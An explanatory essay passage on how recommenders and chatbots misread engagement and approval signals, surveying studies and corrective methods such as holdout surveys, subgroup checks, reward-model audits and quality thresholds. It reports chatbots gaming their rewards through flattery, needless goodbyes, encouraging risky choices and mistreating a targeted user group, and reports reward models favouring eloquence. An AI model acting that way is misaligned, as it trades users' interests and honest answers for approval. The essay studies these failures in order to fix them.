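A company can compare its training signal with a second measure that it hasn't trained on. The check assumes that the two measures go wrong in different ways. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a check on Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asked randomly chosen users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, and compared the answers with its existing rules for inferring interests. When the rules classed a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the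 time.

Meta then trained a model on the survey answers and used its predictions in ranking. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Ranking with a model trained on survey answers should improve those answers, just as training a chatbot on thumbs-ups should get it more of them, so the 0.34% drop in rule violations is more independent evidence, though the change is small.

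Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Facebook used separate data for training and checking. In 2022 it trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the predictions in ranking. A survey measure of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8 to 10% less common. Because the model hadn't learned from that survey, the higher score is better evidence that the feed improved than it would otherwise be.

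The measures closest to approval are often too insensitive to detect the misreading. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A company needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions, it found no difference in general well-being. That result rules out a large effect on the average user, but not a small effect or a large effect on a few people. Narrower questions work better. One platform reported that it could reduce teenagers' experience of unwanted contact from strangers but found it much harder to raise their general well-being.

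### Looking for harm that an average conceals

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Suppose an A/B test gives each version to 10,000 people, and the new version harms a vulnerable 2% of them by 0.5 standard deviations on some measure of approval. The average falls by only 0.01, and a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.04 or more. Comparing just the 200 vulnerable people in each group would probably reveal the harm, because that comparison can detect differences of about 0.28.

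The comparison has to use a measure other than engagement. In the invented audiences at the start, the vulnerable group watched the most, so comparing watch time across groups would have made them look like the most satisfied users.

*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) breaks down results by outlet in a simulation based on Facebook posts from five American news outlets. A recommender that aimed for comments gave CBS readers fewer posts they disliked but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox and The New York Times. The researchers had to estimate satisfaction from each outlet's overall reactions, so the simulation demonstrates the method better than it measures real readers' opinions.

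Breaking results down by group works only if the company knows which groups to compare. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot learned to mistreat users who liked red, and few analysts would think to split results by favourite colour. Testing every possible group creates false alarms, since about five in a hundred unaffected groups will show a difference at the usual 5% threshold. A company can instead look at the people who receive the most of a particular kind of content. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. This method removes the need to guess who is vulnerable, but the company still needs a tool that can detect the content. Meta's existing tools missed nearly all the sensitive posts in its study of teenagers.

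### Finding out which features earn reward

For chatbots, engineers can also examine the reward model itself. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label replies in HH-RLHF, the collection of crowdworkers' choices between answers, for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the data was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were things that a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted

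reward = effect of the prompt + Σ βᵢ × featureᵢ

where featureᵢ is 1 if a reply has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the prompt and the other labelled features stay the same.

One study compared two versions of an open-source reward model, one trained on other data and one also trained on HH-RLHF. The added training raised the β coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the coefficient for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The model had mostly learned what it was supposed to, but it still gave higher scores for eloquence.

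A regression can't prove that eloquence itself raises the reward, because eloquent replies may also be better in ways that nobody labelled. Revel and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite 1% of the data in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When rewriting made the preferred reply sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the other reply rose by 13%. OpenAI could have run a similar test before its April 2025 update by rewriting candid replies as flattering ones and checking whether the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback went up.

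Even before any rewriting, the reward model scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may be human mistakes rather than the model's. In pairs where both versions of the reward model matched the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo also matched it 86% of the time. Where neither did, GPT-4 Turbo matched it only 34% of the time. But two language models may share a bias, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different model assigned them.

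The method's biggest weakness is that engineers find only the features they think to list. A list of 19 general qualities would have missed Meta's goodbyes unless it included farewells. The method also can't show which features deserve a reward. The β for warmth would be the same whether warmth earns points because users value it or because it distracts them from errors.

### Predicting what viewers would say in a survey

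Once a company has found a misreading, it can try to replace the signal with better evidence. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used surveys about individual items. YouTube, for example, asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as valued, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. This method assumes that people can judge a video soon after watching it and that the answers of those who respond represent everyone's.

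One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, videos with predicted ratings two standard deviations above the mean get actual ratings only 0.4 standard deviations above it, on average. Such predictions can still improve a feed that chooses among thousands of videos, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person will approve of a particular video.

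*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortage of survey answers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou asks users, in a box below the video, whether they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The box appears on about 0.5% of views, and users respond to it less than 2% of the time, so the company gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the viewing data would overwhelm these answers. Li and colleagues therefore reserved a small set of parameters that only survey answers can change. The main ranker uses the output of these parameters, and an extra training loss pushes the ranker to place satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

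In a seven-day A/B test on two parts of the app, dissatisfied survey answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and satisfied ones rose by 0.9% and 0.5%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent. This suggests that using survey answers can improve a feed without reducing use, at least for a week. But Li and colleagues also treat the extra time on the app as a sign of "sustained user value", even though the survey was supposed to replace the assumption that more time means more value.

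The timing of the question can bias the answers. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who swipe away immediately are never asked. The wording also affects the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and that asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Meta's question is particularly weak for vulnerable users, because a patient who can't stop watching dieting videos might truthfully answer that they match her interests "a great deal".

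A platform's survey model may also have little influence on its feed. YouTube says it optimises for satisfaction, but the non-profit Mozilla argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

### Return visits in place of session length

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed, impulse can lengthen a session but only the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app. If that is right, return visits should be better evidence of approval than time spent.

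Return visits can distinguish two changes from that model that look identical by session length. Both lengthened sessions from two items to three, but one raised the user's utility from 2 to 3 and the other lowered it to 1. Suppose the chance of returning the next day is 20% for each unit of utility. Then 40% of users return after using the starting version, 60% after the better one and 20% after the worse one.

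If the worse version also forms a habit, the advantage can disappear. Suppose habit brings back half of the people who would otherwise have stayed away. The return rate becomes

0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60

which is the same as for the better version.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tried to connect return visits to particular recommendations. They asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They put the question both to people who had watched the video and to people who had skipped it, which avoids the bias in Kuaishou's timing. The answers predicted next-day return better than engagement did, and better than surveys about interests or whether a video was worth the time. The improvement in prediction was greatest for people with little history on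 the platform. When Meta added a model that predicts the answers to its ranking, retention, engagement and measures of content quality all improved in a 14-day test.

This is good evidence that the question measures intention to return, but weaker evidence that it measures approval, because the researchers judged the question by whether people came back. A smoker who wants to quit could correctly answer that they are "very likely" to smoke again tomorrow. Next-day return also covers only a short period, and the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who delete their accounts may have returned daily until then. Asking people whether they are glad they came back would help distinguish habit from approval.

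### Learning what each person's signals mean

The same action can mean different things depending on the person and the setting. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube director Beaupré says that time spent may be more informative on a television, and likes and dislikes more informative on a phone, where they are easier to give. With interaction-grounded learning, engineers try to infer these meanings from the data instead of assigning points to each action by hand.

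Maghakian and colleagues built a method for recommenders in which a user can be satisfied with an item, indifferent to it or dissatisfied with it. They assume that each user expresses these responses in the same way for every item, and that users would be indifferent to most items shown at random. The method trains a model to guess, from a user's identity and reaction, which item they saw. A user's clicks won't help the model guess if they click on everything, but a comment will help a lot if they comment on only a few kinds of post.

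The rule for detecting a strong response comes from Bayes' rule. If a reaction means indifference, then

P(item | user, reaction) = P(indifferent | user, item) × P(item | user) / P(indifferent | user)

The first factor on the right can't exceed 1, and P(indifferent | user) is above one half by assumption, so the probability of the item can at most double. If a reaction more than doubles it, the user must have been satisfied or dissatisfied.

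Suppose a service picks at random from ten images, so each has a 10% chance of being shown. If a click raises the model's estimate of that chance for the image shown to only 12%, the image gets no reward. If a reaction raises it to 35%, the image gets a reward of 1, or −1/α if the reaction was clearly negative, such as a dislike. α is the share of bad experiences that users mark with such a signal. Dividing by α makes each dislike also count for the bad experiences that nobody marked, much as inverse propensity weighting accounts for results that nobody saw.

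Maghakian and colleagues tested the method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. Relative to a common baseline, a recommender that learned only from clicks drew 31% more dislikes, while theirs drew 8% fewer. A simpler version with only two states, satisfied or not, did badly because it treated strong dislike as a success. The three-state version showed no clear difference from the company's hand-built reward in clicks, likes or dislikes, so the results don't support the researchers' claim that it outperforms that reward. Matching the hand-built reward would still save engineers a lot of trial and error.

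The method can't distinguish attention from approval. If a patient lingers on dieting videos and little else, her lingering strongly predicts what she saw, so the method will give those videos a reward of 1 unless she also presses dislike. Someone must also decide in advance which signals are clearly negative. In their Facebook simulation, the researchers chose the angry face, although people also use it on posts they want others to see.

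### Waiting until the consequences are known

Some mistakes become apparent if the user rates an answer later. Someone who is pleased with a false booking confirmation will rate it much lower after arriving at the restaurant and finding no table.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should use delayed evidence of this kind for advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but over several weeks it can keep the user from an honest assessment. They suggest three kinds of training signal:

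- Scores for single replies, based on qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. This is the cheapest.
- A model that predicts how a conversation will turn out from its early part.
- Comparisons between whole conversations, based on whether users later felt regret or had gained clarity. This is the most expensive, because the company has to follow up with users.

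The article argues for trying these methods but does not test them. The easier options, which rely on scores or predictions, would replace one proxy with another, and someone would still have to show that these match later outcomes. Follow-up answers may come from an unusual minority, and collecting them may intrude on users' privacy. Anderson and colleagues want voluntary participation and minimal data collection, which would protect users but leave even fewer answers to learn from.

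Collecting feedback later also doesn't help when users never discover the mistake. For example, the Claude users who went on believing conspiracy theories might have expressed gratitude in a later survey.

A company could save time by having a language model simulate the consequences of an answer before anyone rates it. The ratings would then depend on how realistic the simulation was. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, risky choices turned out well, so even ratings given after the outcome rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

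### Buttons for rejecting recommendations

A "not interested" button lets people correct a recommender directly, but it works only if users know about it and press it, and the platform acts on their feedback. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a survey of 300 American adults, 44% of whom didn't know YouTube had such a button. Of those who did, 82.8% often used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

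The researchers also tested YouTube itself by giving accounts a history of unwanted videos and then trying to remove that topic from the recommendations. Neither step had much effect on the recommendations that appear while a video is playing. Since the history barely changed them, the buttons had little to undo there, and the test can't show that the buttons fail.

The better-documented problem with user controls is that few people use them. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform raised use as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find or prompting people to use them. Defaults matter even more. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

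Few people use negative feedback buttons, so a platform can't treat an unused button as approval. But it can learn from the people who do press one and rank similar posts lower for everyone, as Facebook did with its model of negative feedback. Organised groups can then use the button to bury a post. Some platforms respond by limiting how much one person's reports count or by giving users trust scores, but this requires them to judge whose objections are sincere.

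### Low weights and quality thresholds

A company that keeps a flawed signal can reduce the damage by giving the signal a low weight. Meta gives its Reels survey predictions only a modest influence on ranking. A low weight may not be enough, since goodbyes became more common even at the lower of the two weights Meta gave hearts. The company can instead set a minimum quality and use the signal only to choose among answers that meet it.

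Suppose a chatbot writes three replies to a question, and two models score them out of ten for quality and for how likely they are to earn a heart. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Quality | Heart score | Average of the two | With a minimum quality of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | Allowed |
| Correct and warm | 7.5 | 6 | 6.75 | Allowed, and chosen |
| Needless goodbye | 4 | 10 | 7 | Excluded |

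With the weighted sum, the goodbye wins because its high heart score makes up for its low quality. With the threshold, no heart score can make up for low quality, so the warm reply wins. The heart score is still used to choose between two good answers.

A lower weight would also have worked here, because the goodbye wins only if the weight on hearts is above about 0.47. But the right weight varies between messages. If a user types gibberish, the best real reply might score 5 for quality and 3 for hearts, and the same goodbye would beat it at any weight above 0.125. This fits what happened at Meta, where needless goodbyes were most common after unclear messages. A threshold also needs a rule for such cases, since neither reply reaches 7. If the rule is to choose the reply with the highest quality, the chatbot will ask what the user meant.

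The threshold works only if the quality score is accurate. If the quality model mistakenly gives the goodbye a 7.2, that reply passes and wins on its heart score. Optimisation will also favour replies that only just pass. For example, a reply that praises the user lavishly, with a quality of 7 and a heart score of 9, would beat the correct and warm one. Williams and colleagues' filter failed similarly, by letting borderline replies through. Engineers therefore need to keep reading the replies that pass, especially those just above the threshold.

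### Recommending something besides the favourites

Exposure bias needs a different remedy, since a platform can't learn that someone loves a subject it never shows them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items, and the user picks the best option, which may be neither. Popular items have a typical value V to everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a fraction p of users and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero. Each item's value also varies at random.

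With two popular items on offer, the chance that the user picks something and the average utility are

engagement = 2eⱽ / (1 + 2eⱽ)

utility = ln(1 + 2eⱽ)

If V = 1, these are 0.84 and 1.86. For most users, replacing one popular item with a niche one lowers engagement to 0.76. Besbes and colleagues proved that when p is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show niche items.

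Their alternative starts with one item of each kind and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is a fan of the niche. If that probability falls below its starting value, the platform switches to popular items only. The next table compares this policy with showing only popular items, for very small p. The discount factor is how much the platform values each interaction relative to the one before.

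| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform loses almost no engagement, because most users soon get popular items again. In simulations, a simpler policy offered a mixture of items for a fixed period, then offered whichever kind the user had chosen more often. It showed a similar pattern without advance information about how users' tastes varied.

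The size of the benefit depends on the assumption that fans value niche items more as fans become rarer. If 1% of users are fans, each niche item is worth 99 times as much to them as a popular one. If it were worth only three times as much, even a platform that knew every fan from the start could raise average utility by only about 1%. Nobody has tested the policy on live users. The policy also assumes that people choose what is best for them, so it can correct for a narrow selection but would treat compulsive viewing as strong enthusiasm.

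### Who decides which preferences count

Every correction requires judging which evidence to believe when a person's actions and answers disagree. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can try different survey wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly measured the company's opinion of the posts, although it appeared to measure users' opinions.

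*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a platform should find out people's meta-preferences, which are their feelings about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. A recommender that changed both tastes would be doing what the person wanted, so a rule against changing people's preferences would be too broad. Someone's choices can show that a taste has changed, but not whether they welcome the change.

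Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender tell users what it has inferred about their preferences and let them correct it. A user could confirm a liking for 1970s musicals or dismiss it as an anomaly. The eating-disorder patients who searched for videos they didn't endorse would at least have had a chance to object. The proposal is untested, and Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might also learn to change users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. The proposal also relies on users to answer sincerely and to have a settled view of what they want.

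The strongest objection to going beyond what users choose is the risk of paternalism. A chatbot that withholds agreement for someone's own good may impose its maker's values, and the user may know their own life better. In response, Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that would let users choose between a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them and a coach who challenges them. The chatbot would explain its disagreements briefly, and users could overrule it.

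This answers much of the objection, because the user has agreed to be challenged and can stop at any time. But few people change their settings, and those who most enjoy flattery may be least likely to ask for a coach. Most people will therefore get whatever the default is, as they did with Meta's like counts. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels can steer people, and want auditors to examine both. Keeping the existing default isn't neutral either, since training a chatbot on immediate ratings already favours what users want in the moment over what they would endorse later.

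### When less agreement means less learning

If a company reduces flattery by training a chatbot to keep its answers when users push back, the chatbot may ignore good evidence, because those users are sometimes right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model answered correctly, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

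Before extra training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence. The researchers then trained each model to resist pressure and tested it on four sets of questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the model gave in less often, but in nine of those 12 it also became worse at using evidence. In the most severe case, on fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often and corrected its mistakes 54 points less often.

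The two behaviours seem to rely on many of the same neurons. For one set of questions, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour, and between 32 and 45 of them were the same, depending on the model. This overlap makes it difficult, but not impossible, to suppress one behaviour without affecting the other. On questions about obscure people and works, Llama-3.1-8B became both more resistant to pressure and better at using evidence. Training on both goals together also helped, although seven of the 16 combinations did not improve on both.

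All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the evidence was always correct, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to users who cite unreliable sources. But they do show that measuring only sycophancy is not enough, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score for resisting pressure. A company that rewards low sycophancy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, also needs to test whether the model accepts a correction when the user is right.
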